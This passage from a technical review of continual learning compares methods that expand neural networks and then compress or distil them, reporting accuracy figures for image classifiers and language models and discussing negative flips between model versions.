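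The scores are now mainly of historical interest because these small networks learned from scratch. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a method based on a large pre-trained network reached 83.4% on CIFAR-100 after ten rounds, while no method trained from scratch reached 60%. The pre-trained network had already learned from millions of other photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the methods retain old classes.

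### Losses inherited from earlier rounds

Compression lowers accuracy by one or two points per round, but this figure excludes damage that the expanded model has already inherited from earlier rounds. Ferdinand and colleagues also ran FECIL with different distillation inputs, leaving the expansion step unchanged. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 after the last of ten rounds. "Blending" averages two whole images, and "patches" pastes part of one image into another.

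| Inputs for distillation | Expanded | Compressed | Compression cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 63.55% | 61.59% | 1.96 |
| Blending any two training images | 64.53% | 61.81% | 2.72 |
| Blending with stored old images | 64.47% | 62.98% | 1.49 |
| Patches from any training image | 66.04% | 63.22% | 2.82 |
| Patches from stored old images | 67.31% | 66.10% | 1.21 |

When compressed with ordinary images, the model loses 1.96 points in the last round. Compressing with patches from stored images reduces this loss by only 0.75 points, but the final model is 4.51 points better because the expanded model was already 3.76 points better before this compression. Since the runs differ only in how they compress, that earlier advantage must come from the compressions in previous rounds.

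Such losses can persist because each round freezes the backbone produced by the previous compression. Only the new backbone can relearn a missing feature, and it has only a few stored images of each old class to learn from.

Some of the 3.76-point difference may be new learning rather than avoided loss from accumulated compression, because pasting patches into training images often makes classifiers more accurate in general. Patches from any training image improved the expanded model by 2.49 points over ordinary images, even though they are not weighted toward old classes. Taking the patches from stored images added another 1.27 points. This smaller gain is probably closer to the effect of better protecting old classes, but both methods compress the model every round, so neither shows what it would have scored without compression.

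### Comparison with DER

DER approximates the missing FECIL run without compression, because FECIL largely copies DER's expansion step. These are the last-round accuracies on CIFAR-100 that Ferdinand and colleagues list, with the number of parameters in each final network.

| | Accuracy, 10 rounds | Parameters | Accuracy, 20 rounds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | 62.08% | 11 million | 57.67% | 11 million |
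| FECIL | 66.10% | 11 million | 60.41% | 11 million |
| DER without pruning | 65.22% | 112 million | 62.48% | 224 million |

After ten rounds, FECIL scores 0.9 points higher than DER with a tenth of the parameters, but after twenty it scores 2.1 points lower. The ten-round result alone would suggest that nine compressions did not reduce accuracy. However, Ferdinand and colleagues took DER's scores from earlier publications and trained their own model with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions. If the published runs used simpler distortions, some of FECIL's advantage comes from AutoAugment.

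In *Grow, Assess, Compress*, Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues (2026) trained DER on CIFAR-100 with and without AutoAugment, using a smaller backbone. AutoAugment raised its accuracy after ten rounds from 60.5% to 68.8%. Differences in augmentation probably also explain why earlier papers disagree about whether FOSTER is more accurate than DER. Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 72.9% for FOSTER, which they trained with AutoAugment, and 69.74% for DER. Zhou and colleagues used only simple distortions for every method and got the same 69.74% for DER but only 66.5% for FOSTER.

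DER clearly outperforms FOSTER when both are trained in the same way. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DER scored 58.6% in the last of ten rounds and FOSTER scored 53.2%. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues measured 60.5% for DER and 54.2% for FOSTER. These gaps of 5 to 6 points are much larger than FOSTER's measured accuracy loss in any single round, as one would expect if losses build up. However, they also include the benefit of DER's ten backbones and other differences between the methods.

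Another test for accumulation is to divide the same 100 classes into 20 rounds instead of 10, which roughly doubles the number of compressions. The table shows how many percentage points last-round accuracy falls as a result. Differences in image distortion matter less here because each method is compared with itself.

| | DER | FOSTER | FECIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdinand and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
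| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 4.6 | 3.8 | – |
| Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 3.6 | 6.4 | – |
| Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 2.4 | 9.4 | – |

In three of the four rows, the methods that compress lose 2 to 7 points more than DER. In the fourth, from Zhou and colleagues, DER loses slightly more. DER also has twice as many backbones after 20 rounds as after 10, which may reduce its loss. The evidence therefore favours accumulation but does not reliably show how large it is.

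Storing more old images can make up for much of the difference in accuracy. In the small networks that Zhou and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, a backbone has about 464,000 parameters and takes up as much storage as 603 images. They gave FOSTER 7,431 stored images instead of 2,000, so that it used the same total memory as DER with ten backbones. FOSTER then reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for DER.

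Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues repeated this comparison with 20 rounds, where the same rule allows FOSTER to store 13,466 images. Storing that many instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 63.3%, above DER's 56.9%. The single small backbone could evidently hold much more than it had before, so its size was not the main reason for the low score. On ImageNet-100, storing 7,639 images instead of 2,000 raised FOSTER's accuracy from 51.4% to 59.8%, still below DER's 64.6%. The experiment does not show whether the remaining gap on ImageNet-100 is due to capacity or to the number of old images.

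### Merging only while a backbone has room

Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues propose a compromise called GRACE. It trains a new backbone in every round, as DER does, but then decides whether to keep it or merge it with the previous one. The decision depends on how fully the previous backbone uses its features. Let $p_i$ be the strength of the $i$-th independent direction in which the features vary, as a share of the total. For $n$ images and $d$ features, the saturation score is

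$$s = \frac{1}{\min(n,d)}\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) .$$

Suppose there are four features and many more than four images. If the features vary equally in four directions, the score is 1. If one direction accounts for 70% of the variation and the others for 10% each, the exponential of the entropy is about 2.56 and the score is 0.64. A low score suggests that the backbone has room to learn more.

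GRACE merges the two backbones if the score is below a threshold and otherwise keeps both. Each merge lowers the threshold, because Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues assume that merging slightly damages what the backbone has already learned. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each time. If the score stayed at 0.64, it would be below the first three thresholds (0.8, 0.72 and 0.648), so GRACE would merge three times. The fourth threshold would be 0.583, so GRACE would keep both backbones. The threshold then returns to 0.8, the older backbone stays frozen permanently, and only the newer one can take part in later merges.

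The parameter counts show that GRACE ended the ten-round test on CIFAR-100 with five backbones, so it had merged five of the nine new ones and kept four.

| | Backbones, DER | Backbones, GRACE | Accuracy, DER | Accuracy, GRACE | Accuracy, FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 rounds | 10 | 5 | 60.5% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 rounds | 20 | 10 | 56.9% | 57.4% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, 26 rounds in all | 26 | 7 | 59.0% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
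| ImageNet-100, 10 rounds | 10 | 7 | 67.0% | 66.8% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 20 rounds | 20 | 12 | 64.6% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

GRACE merged most often in the 26-round test, where each round after the first added only two classes. It merged 19 of the 25 new backbones and ended 0.9 points below DER, its largest shortfall. In the other tests, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues used one fixed class order, so differences this small mean little. They do not report accuracy just before and after each merge, but judging from the final scores, the merges together seem to have lowered accuracy by no more than about a point.

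FOSTER, which always returns to one backbone, scored 6 to 13 points below GRACE in these tests. The two methods also train and distil differently, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy the additional merges lose. GRACE does not keep the model at its original size. It needed five backbones after ten rounds, so a phone with room for one could not run it.

In GRACE, the student's backbone starts as a weighted average of the two backbones it replaces. The weight on the older backbone rises with its share of the classes and with the imbalance between new and old images. If the older backbone covers 40 classes with 50 stored images each, and the new one covers 10 classes with 500 each, these two quantities are $40/50 = 0.8$ and $500/550 \approx 0.91$. Their simple average would give the older backbone a weight of about 0.85. GRACE can also use an average that emphasizes the larger quantity.

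The student then learns to match the larger network's class scores, its internal features and the correct labels. A temporary layer translates the student's features into those of the two old backbones. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues removed parts of this procedure in the ten-round CIFAR-100 test:

| Starts from weighted average | Matches features | Matches class scores | Last-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
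| No | No | Yes | 38.4% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| Yes | No | No | 54.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 58.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 59.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60.8% |

The starting point makes the biggest difference. Without it, the full distillation loss gives 47.6%, less than the weighted average achieves with no distillation. A network of the same shape can reach 60.8%, so the poor results come from the merging procedure rather than a lack of capacity. An equal average of the two backbones already gives 60.0%. The more careful weighting matters most in the tests that begin with 50 classes, where it adds 1.7 to 2.3 points. Matching the features as well as the class scores adds 1.9 points, whereas Guo and colleagues found weak results for feature matching with their compact classifier.

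### Compressing a model for cheaper use

A developer can also keep the large model for training and compress only the deployed copy. The next round starts from the large model, so losses from compression do not carry over. Liu, Huttunen and Honkala (2025) tested this in *Low-Complexity Inference in Continual Learning via Compressed Knowledge Transfer* with a pre-trained network of 21.3 million parameters. The network learned CIFAR-100 in ten rounds without stored images from earlier rounds. An earlier version of the network supplied target outputs for the old classes, but only on new images.

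The large model reached 47.3% accuracy. Liu and colleagues then pruned it at a ratio of 40% and fine-tuned the smaller copy on the latest classes. The resulting model had 12.4 million parameters and 20.4% accuracy. Compressing the final model once thus lost 27 points, more than ten times the largest loss in Ferdinand and colleagues' table. Fine-tuning normally repairs the damage from pruning, but here it could do so only for the latest classes. It may even have caused further forgetting of the old classes, since they were missing from the training data.

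When Liu and colleagues instead pruned the network during the first round and trained the smaller version on all later classes, it reached 44.3% accuracy with 11.3 million parameters. A network of about this size could therefore come within 3 points of the large one. Accuracy did not fall steadily as they pruned more. With early pruning, it was 42.3% at a pruning ratio of 30% and 42.5% at 50%, so small differences between settings are not informative.

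Liu and colleagues also tried distillation, with the large network as the teacher and a separate small network as the student. In each round after the first, the student learned the new classes from labelled images and the old ones from the teacher's outputs. The teacher learned the new classes only afterwards. The researchers tried updating the teacher first, as an expand-then-distill cycle does, but this worked slightly worse.

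A student with 2.3 million parameters reached 40.2%. The same network, also pre-trained, reached 18.7% without the teacher. A student of a different design came within 4 points of the large model, with 11.8 million parameters and about a fiftieth of the computation per image. Parameter counts alone can therefore be a poor guide to how much computation a compressed model needs.

The teacher helps only if it has learned the classes well. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of aircraft, with about 64 training images per class. When neither network was pre-trained, the student scored 8.7% with a large teacher and 11.6% without one. When both were pre-trained, the student scored 40.5%.

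## Experiments on language models

Researchers have mostly tested expansion and compression on language models in separate experiments. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have expanded a language model and distilled it back to its original size several times while testing both old and new abilities. A few methods use parts of this approach. *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (2026) trains low-rank updates on new data and periodically integrates them into one lasting update. *Weight Factorization and Centralization for Continual Learning in Speech Recognition* (2025) also compresses what its temporary low-rank updates have learned back into the main model, but it does so in a speech recognition model.

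### Expanding a code model and merging it back

The closest experiment to a full cycle is a single round on a model that writes computer code. In *XFT*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) expanded a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on 110,000 programming instructions, and returned it to its original size by averaging weights instead of distilling.

The expansion copies each feed-forward layer into eight identical experts, and a router chooses six of them for each token. One shared expert is always among the six, so it trains on all the data. If the router gives the best-matching ordinary expert a score of 0.4, the shared expert gets a weight of 0.6 and the five chosen ordinary experts divide the other 0.4. The weights always add up to 1, so the expanded layer gives the same output as the original as long as the experts are identical.

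Extra parameters alone did not help. Without a shared expert, the expanded model solved 56.7% of the Python problems in the HumanEval+ test, slightly fewer than the 57.3% the original model solved after ordinary fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues think the router spread the training data too thinly across the experts. With the shared expert, the score rose to 62.2%.

To shrink the model again, they replace the eight experts in each layer with a weighted average:

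$$\bar W = \lambda W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{8} \alpha_i W_i .$$

Here $W_1$ is the shared expert and $\lambda$ its fixed share. The other shares $\alpha_i$ add up to $1-\lambda$, and a short training run on the same programming data adjusts them. The table compares the merged model with the expanded one, and with the original model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| | Fine-tuning only | Expanded model | Merged model |
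|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (HumanEval+) | 57.3% | 62.2% | 64.6% |
| Simpler Python problems (MBPP+) | 49.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Six other programming languages | 34.9% | 37.5% | 37.9% |
| Data science problems (DS-1000) | 25.9% | 30.0% | 29.3% |
| HumanEval+, with a 3-billion-parameter model | 56.1% | 59.1% | 62.2% |
| HumanEval+, with a 6.7-billion-parameter model | 70.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% |

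The merged model kept nearly all of the gains from expansion. Its largest loss was on the data science problems, where it kept 3.4 of the 4.1 points (83%). Merging also appeared to raise some scores, but the evidence for this is weaker because HumanEval+ has only 164 problems and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's improvement amounts to four of them. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than Ding and colleagues' method even with the same training budget.

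One clear loss is not visible in the averages. On problems that use the software library TensorFlow, the merge reduced accuracy from 23.5% to 16.9%, below the 21.1% that ordinary fine-tuning reached.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually gives a poor network. It probably works here because the experts start as copies and train only briefly, so they stay similar. Even averaging with the untrained starting shares (75% for the shared expert and about 3.6% for each of the others) gave 64.0% on HumanEval+, solving one problem fewer than with the trained shares. A plain average had also worked almost as well as a weighted one in Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues' image classifiers.

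The experiment does not test forgetting, because the model was a code model from the start and the tests in the table all involve code. Ding and colleagues also applied the method to a small general-purpose model and tested it on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The expanded model scored 26.1% and the merged one 26.3%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so we cannot tell from these scores whether merging preserved any knowledge.

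### Expansion without compression

Adila and colleagues tested forgetting directly, but without the compression step. They widened Google's one-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 using the function-preserving method described earlier, and trained separate models on four tasks: translating between English and French, judging whether one scientific statement follows from another, answering science questions, and solving math word problems.

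To measure what the models retained, they used WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks which of two nouns a sentence refers to. In their plots, the model lost almost all of its WinoGrande accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on translation or on scientific statements. When only the duplicates were trainable, the widened model stayed close to its original accuracy and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on most of the new tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

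Two details suggest that the contrast overstates how much ordinary fine-tuning makes a model forget. Guessing between two nouns would give about 50%, so a score near zero probably means that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, not that it had lost the underlying knowledge. Adila and colleagues also trained every method with a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 0.001, 200 times the rate in Behrouz and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Large steps can make forgetting worse, so ordinary fine-tuning might have kept more knowledge at a lower rate.

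Mathematics was harder to add. Training only the duplicates gave lower scores on the word problems than G-Train, which also trains the original incoming weights. But WinoGrande accuracy declined gradually with G-Train as more layers were widened, while freezing the original weights kept it within about 2 points regardless of the number of widened layers.

Adila and colleagues also looked at how much each layer changed during ordinary fine-tuning. The complex changes for translation were mostly in the middle and later layers, while those for scientific statements were mostly in the early ones. Mathematics changed nearly every layer. For the simpler tasks, widening only the nine or ten layers that changed most worked as well as widening all of them. This makes the model about 30% larger instead of 60%, so a later compression step would have less to remove. Finding those layers requires a preliminary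 fine-tuning run.

The researchers compared function vectors from before and after training to check whether the network's old abilities were intact. Attention heads pass information between tokens in a transformer, and a function vector adds up the activity of the few heads that matter most when the model works out a task from examples. A similarity of 1 means that the vector still points in its original direction. After training on scientific statements, the similarity was 0.95 for the widened model and 0.28 for the fine-tuned one. After training on translation, the difference was smaller, 0.76 against 0.58.

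Freezing a model's old weights does not guarantee that it keeps what it learned. When Adila and colleagues added layers that started at zero and trained only those, WinoGrande accuracy fell sharply as they added more layers. In *SCALE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) also found severe forgetting when they made a model deeper and taught it facts about invented people. Their method freezes the original weights, widens the network and trains only some of the added weights. After further training on Korean text, a model expanded this way forgot less English than the alternatives and made competitive gains in Korean.

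### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an announcement from October 2026, presents its method as a way for language models to keep learning new facts after release. The method adds parameters and uses distillation, but it distills a smaller network into a larger one and does not shrink the model afterwards, so it is not an expand-then-distill cycle.

Before a fast-updating block changes, a "sleep" phase transfers the block's knowledge to a new low-rank expert in the next slower block. The model first computes the fast block's weight update without applying it. The current model then acts as the teacher for a student that has the updated weights but not the fast block's old experts, so the new expert must learn whatever the student would otherwise lose. The model applies the update after this distillation.

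Suppose the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the next block every 10,000. The slower block then receives ten new experts before its own weights change. At that point it passes its knowledge to a still slower block, and its experts are reset in turn. The slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to, so its experts accumulate.

Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the extra parameters into the model from the start and masking them, or leaving them out of all calculations, until a sleep phase uses them. This keeps the total size fixed, but a phone would have to store the reserve parameters from the first day, and they would eventually run out. In their experiments, each token activated the same number of parameters as in the base model.

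The experiments used three text classification problems in which new classes arrive over time: 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of banking query, and 70 categories of Wikipedia article. With models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the sleep method had the highest accuracy on all three. It was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, than a method that relies on an external classifier, and than the same block structure without the distillation step. The last comparison suggests that distillation improves accuracy beyond what the different update rates achieve alone.

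Another experiment taught a model two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model given the teaching material only in its prompt lost most of its ability when it had to handle both. With three consolidation stages, the sleep method scored nearly as well as it had on each language alone, and it did worse with fewer stages. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the model to forget at least one of the languages badly.

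More stages also helped with questions about long documents. On BABILong, a test with facts scattered through very long texts, the sleep method's accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 10 million tokens, while that of two other small models designed for long texts fell sharply beyond about 1 million. All the small models, including the one trained with the sleep method, needed fine-tuning on the benchmark to do well.

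How much the added parameters contribute is less clear. Behrouz and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested an 8-billion-parameter model on problems from three mathematics competitions. The table gives the average percentage solved over 16 attempts. The comparison method is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
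|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.2% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Without added parameters | 78.2% | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Without the reward for imitating the teacher | 76.8% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 76.6% | 67.4% | 45.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation with added parameters | 77.9% | 68.2% | 45.9% |

Adding parameters raised the score in all six comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 1.3 points. Each competition's score is based on 480 attempts at 30 problems, so one point is about five attempts. The test also measures reasoning rather than forgetting. An equivalent comparison on the two languages would have better tested whether the extra capacity protects old knowledge.

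Most of the improvement in learning new facts came from "dreaming", a separate step after consolidation in which the model generates practice material about what it has just learned and trains on the most useful examples. Behrouz and colleagues trained a model on 200 passages, then tested it with questions about them without showing it the text again. It answered 31.9% correctly before any training, 36.2% after training without dreaming, and 46.2% after training with dreaming, so dreaming accounts for 10 of the 14.3 points gained. A developer could use such practice material with or without expanding the model.

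### Pruning and distilling large models

Developers routinely make small language models by shrinking large ones. In Nvidia's Minitron method (2024), they run sample text through a large model, use its internal activity to estimate which parts matter least, remove those parts, and distil the original model into what remains. Some developers repeat the procedure to make progressively smaller models. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes the retraining as effectively a form of continual pre-training, because pruning damages the model's internal structure. The smaller model may therefore fail to recover abilities that the retraining data do not cover.

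In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with one that starts from a sparse model. Their teacher has 30 billion parameters, with 128 experts in each layer, and uses eight experts per token. They copied eight of the experts into one ordinary feed-forward layer, producing a "dense" model that uses all of its 3.3 billion parameters for every token. They then distilled the teacher into this model.

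The choice of experts turned out to matter a great deal. Experts that the router uses often tend to do similar things, so copying several of them wastes space. Kim and colleagues instead look for a set $S$ that is both important and varied, by maximising

$$\log\det K_S, \qquad K_{ij} = \sqrt{I_i I_j}\; G_{ij} .$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of expert $i$ and $G_{ij}$ measures how similar the outputs of experts $i$ and $j$ are. (The full formula adds a small constant to the diagonal.) For two experts of equal importance with identical outputs,

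$$\det\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}=0, \qquad\text{but for two with unrelated outputs}\qquad \det\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=1 ,$$

so the method prefers the unrelated pair.

They trained each student on about 4 billion tokens of web text and averaged its accuracy over five multiple-choice tests, one of them MMLU.

| | Parameters | Average of five tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse teacher | 30 billion | 79.7% | 83.2% |
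| Student from important, varied experts | 3.3 billion | 58.1% | 46.1% |
| Student from the most-used experts | 3.3 billion | 53.5% | 32.7% |
| Student pruned from a dense 32-billion-parameter model | 3.4 billion | 51.8% | 26.6% |
| Student with random feed-forward layers | 3.3 billion | 45.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained in the usual way | 1.7 billion | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained in the usual way | 4 billion | 74.3% | 73.1% |

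Guessing would score 30% on average over the five tests, and the best student kept 57% of its teacher's advantage over guessing. It kept 84% on easy science questions but only 36% on MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge. The student pruned from a dense model scored barely above guessing on MMLU, although its teacher scored 81.9%.

These losses come mainly from the students' short training rather than their size. Qwen3-1.7B is half as big as the best student but scored 66.6%, which is 8.5 points higher. Limited capacity therefore explains at most 13 of the 21.6 points between the best student and its teacher, and the result for Qwen3-4B suggests that the true figure is much lower. Four billion tokens is less than a two-thousandth of what Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3, and the best student was still improving quickly, having scored only 43.4% after 0.3 billion tokens.

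The pruned student in the table also lost its excess parameters in one step. In a shorter comparison with 0.3 billion tokens, shrinking the dense model gradually, with distillation between steps, gave 40.2%, compared with 33.3% for shrinking it in one step. The Minitron approach may therefore do better than its result in the table.

The text used for distillation also matters. The teacher could follow instructions, but Kim and colleagues distilled it on ordinary web pages. The best student learned to pick answers from a list, but when it had to write out its reasoning and answer, 54.5% of its responses were incoherent or stuck in a loop.

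They also tried different distillation losses. The usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, gave 43.4% in the shorter comparison, and weighting them by the student's probabilities gave 37.2%. Matching the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs gave 41.5%, although feature matching had helped Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues' image classifiers.

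### Predicting how much compression loses

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many experiments, that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data, so a developer can estimate the loss before paying for training. Several works apply them to compression, including *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025), which uses the teacher's loss as an input. According to *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such laws generally predict one overall loss, which can stay steady while a particular ability deteriorates.

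Cheng and colleagues therefore fitted mathematics, programming and question answering separately. They calculated loss from the probability a model gives to each token of a correct answer, using a logarithmic unit called the nat. If the loss rises by 1 nat per token, the typical probability of a correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

For pruning, mathematics and programming followed the same kind of curve:

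$$\Delta L = A\left(\frac{1-d}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma} ,$$

where $d$ is the share of weights kept. $A$ is the increase in loss from removing 30% of the weights, and $\gamma$ describes how fast the damage grows. If $\gamma$ were 2, removing 15% would do a quarter as much damage as removing 30%. Question answering did not fit the formula at all, and sometimes improved with pruning. Among twelve public models pruned to the same degree, the size of the changes varied by a factor of about a hundred, and the ability that suffered most was not always the same one.

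Their distillation experiments are closer to the last step of a cycle. They took existing Gemma models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and trained them, through low-rank updates, on text that a larger commercial model had written. For mathematics and programming, the predicted change in loss depends on how often the training repeats the same text:

$$\delta = a \log\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{D}\right) ,$$

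where $T$ is the number of tokens the student trains on and $D$ the number of different tokens available. Repeating every token three times instead of seeing it once doubles the predicted change. Question answering needed a formula with three fitted constants, in which $T$ and $D$ matter separately.

Repetition harmed question answering the most. With about 200,000 training tokens and each text repeated around twelve times, the loss rose by 0.29 nats for the smallest student, 2.55 for the middle one and 4.85 for the largest. With nine times as much distinct text and the same amount of training, the loss fell by about 1 nat for all three. The networks were the same size in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference. A small, often repeated replay memory could cause similar damage in an expand-then-distill cycle, although a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities gets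 more information from each token than one trained only on the teacher's text.

More varied data produced a net improvement on new questions of the same kind, but not on two other collections of questions. Doubling the learning rate made the damage to mathematics and programming performance about ten times greater.

The formulas do not yet predict results accurately enough to replace a trial run. On new sets of training text, the predictions for question answering were off by about 0.5 nats, half the improvement from varied data. The mathematics formula did slightly worse than a simpler baseline. Constants fitted to one family of models also failed on another, so a developer would have to fit them again.

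Cheng and colleagues compare each student with its own starting point, not with its teacher. If the student in an expansion and distillation cycle started from the model in use, this comparison would measure the net effect of the whole update. However, a student could improve by 1 nat and still be far behind the expanded model, so these results do not show how much performance is lost in compression.

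### Putting the two halves together

Adding the loss from one of these studies to the gain from another would not predict the result of a full cycle of expansion and distillation. Kim and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of their teacher's parameters, while distilling Adila and colleagues' widened model back to its original size would remove only three-eighths. Kim and colleagues' students also started as damaged networks, whereas the student in a cycle can start as the intact model already in use.

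The number of parameters removed is a poor predictor of how much performance is lost. Ding and colleagues also shrank their model back to about an eighth of its expanded size, and it lost less than a point on any of its overall scores. Their extra experts had learned from 110,000 examples, whereas the experts that Kim and colleagues discarded held much of what the teacher had learned from its entire training. The loss probably depends more on how much the extra parameters have learned than on how many there are. If so, small, frequent updates should be easier to compress than large ones, but they also require more rounds of expansion and distillation.

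A network of the original size may have enough capacity for a single update of this kind. The billion-parameter Gemma model had the old ability before training, and a network of the same size learned each new task through ordinary fine-tuning, so either ability fits by itself. Adila and colleagues did not train a network of that size on both at once, however, and the two might not fit together.

It is less certain that a student of the original size would keep the old abilities. The widened model kept them because most of its old weights could not change, but the student must change some of those weights to learn the new task. If it trains on French translations without any text on its old subjects, it could forget as badly as the fine-tuned model did.

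A few additions to Adila and colleagues' experiment would settle much of this. After each task, a researcher could distil the widened model into a student that starts from the previous billion-parameter model, then test both the widened model and the student on WinoGrande and every task taught so far. Teaching the four tasks one after another would give four rounds of expansion and distillation, and a parallel run without compression would help estimate how much performance is lost as compression is repeated.

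## Audits of what compressed models lose when average scores hold

Two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Suppose an updated model and the model it replaces each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors never coincide:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

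The models disagree on 20 questions. Ten are negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The other ten are positive flips, which the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The change in the number of correct answers is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative ones, which is zero here, so accuracy stays at 90%. If the two models made exactly the same mistakes, there would be no flips and accuracy would still be 90%.

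In general, if $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the two accuracies, the share of negative flips $N$ lies in the range

$$\max(0,\ a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}})\ \le\ N\ \le\ \min(a_{\text{old}},\ 1 - a_{\text{new}}) .$$

The possible range of negative flips is often wide. FOSTER, for example, had about 62% accuracy both before and after compression in the tenth round on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with anything from no negative flips to negative flips on 38% of the test images.

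An audit of an expand-then-distill cycle needs two comparisons. Comparing the compressed model with the model in use shows the flips that users notice, and comparing it with the expanded model shows the flips that compression caused. No published audit appears to have made both comparisons for a full cycle, so the evidence comes from studies of model updates without compression and of compression without expansion.

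### Negative flips in language model updates

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) counted negative flips between successive versions of a language model, with both versions fine-tuned in the same way for each task. None of these updates involved compression. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips, share of all questions | Share of old correct answers lost |
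|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag (multiple choice) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA (two choices) | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 15% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K (mathematics) | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

The last two columns can differ widely. Phi 1 solved very few problems and Phi 1.5 failed on most of them, so the loss is small as a share of all problems but large as a share of the problems Phi 1 solved. Published rates use both denominators, so readers need to check which one a study uses.

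A negative flip can occur without the new model losing an ability, though a user who relied on the old answer is still worse off. On a test with two choices, a model that can solve half of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score 75% on average. If an equally good model solves the same half and picks again at random on the rest, it will get half of the lucky answers wrong. That makes 12.5% negative flips, which is close to the PIQA figure.

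Echterhoff and colleagues reduced the flips by training a further low-rank update on the new model. Wherever the model being trained predicts the correct next token, it learns to match the new version's probabilities, and elsewhere the old version's. For Llama on HellaSwag, negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, but accuracy also rose to 79.5%, so part of the reduction reflects a better model. The method helped least when the old version was much weaker. For Phi on mathematics, it removed only 2% of the flips and lowered accuracy by 3 points. In an expand-then-distill cycle, the developer could similarly use the currently deployed model as a second teacher.

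Testing only the questions that seemed hard for the old model would miss many flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, again without compression. Among questions that the old model had answered correctly, they compared its confidence on those that flipped with its confidence on those that did not. On a multiple-choice test, when one question of each kind was paired, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one in 74 to 84% of pairs. On programming problems the figure was 44 to 70%, where chance gives 50%.

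Sheng and Lu also tried using the old model for the 10% of requests most likely to flip. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, because it also discarded correct answers from the new model. It also requires storing both models, which is impossible on a phone with room for only one.

Flip rates also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge search results. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of previously correct judgements. With a different prompt, losses were much higher for nearly every model family.

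### Rare and unusual examples

Flips matter more if they consistently fall on the same kinds of input. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in image classifiers. They compressed the classifiers by pruning individual weights and by quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. They did not use distillation or expansion.

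They trained 30 networks for each setting to separate the effect of compression from chance differences between training runs. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the compressed networks differed from the most common answer among the uncompressed ones. The table shows results for ImageNet-1000, with 50,000 test images.

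| | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a different most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
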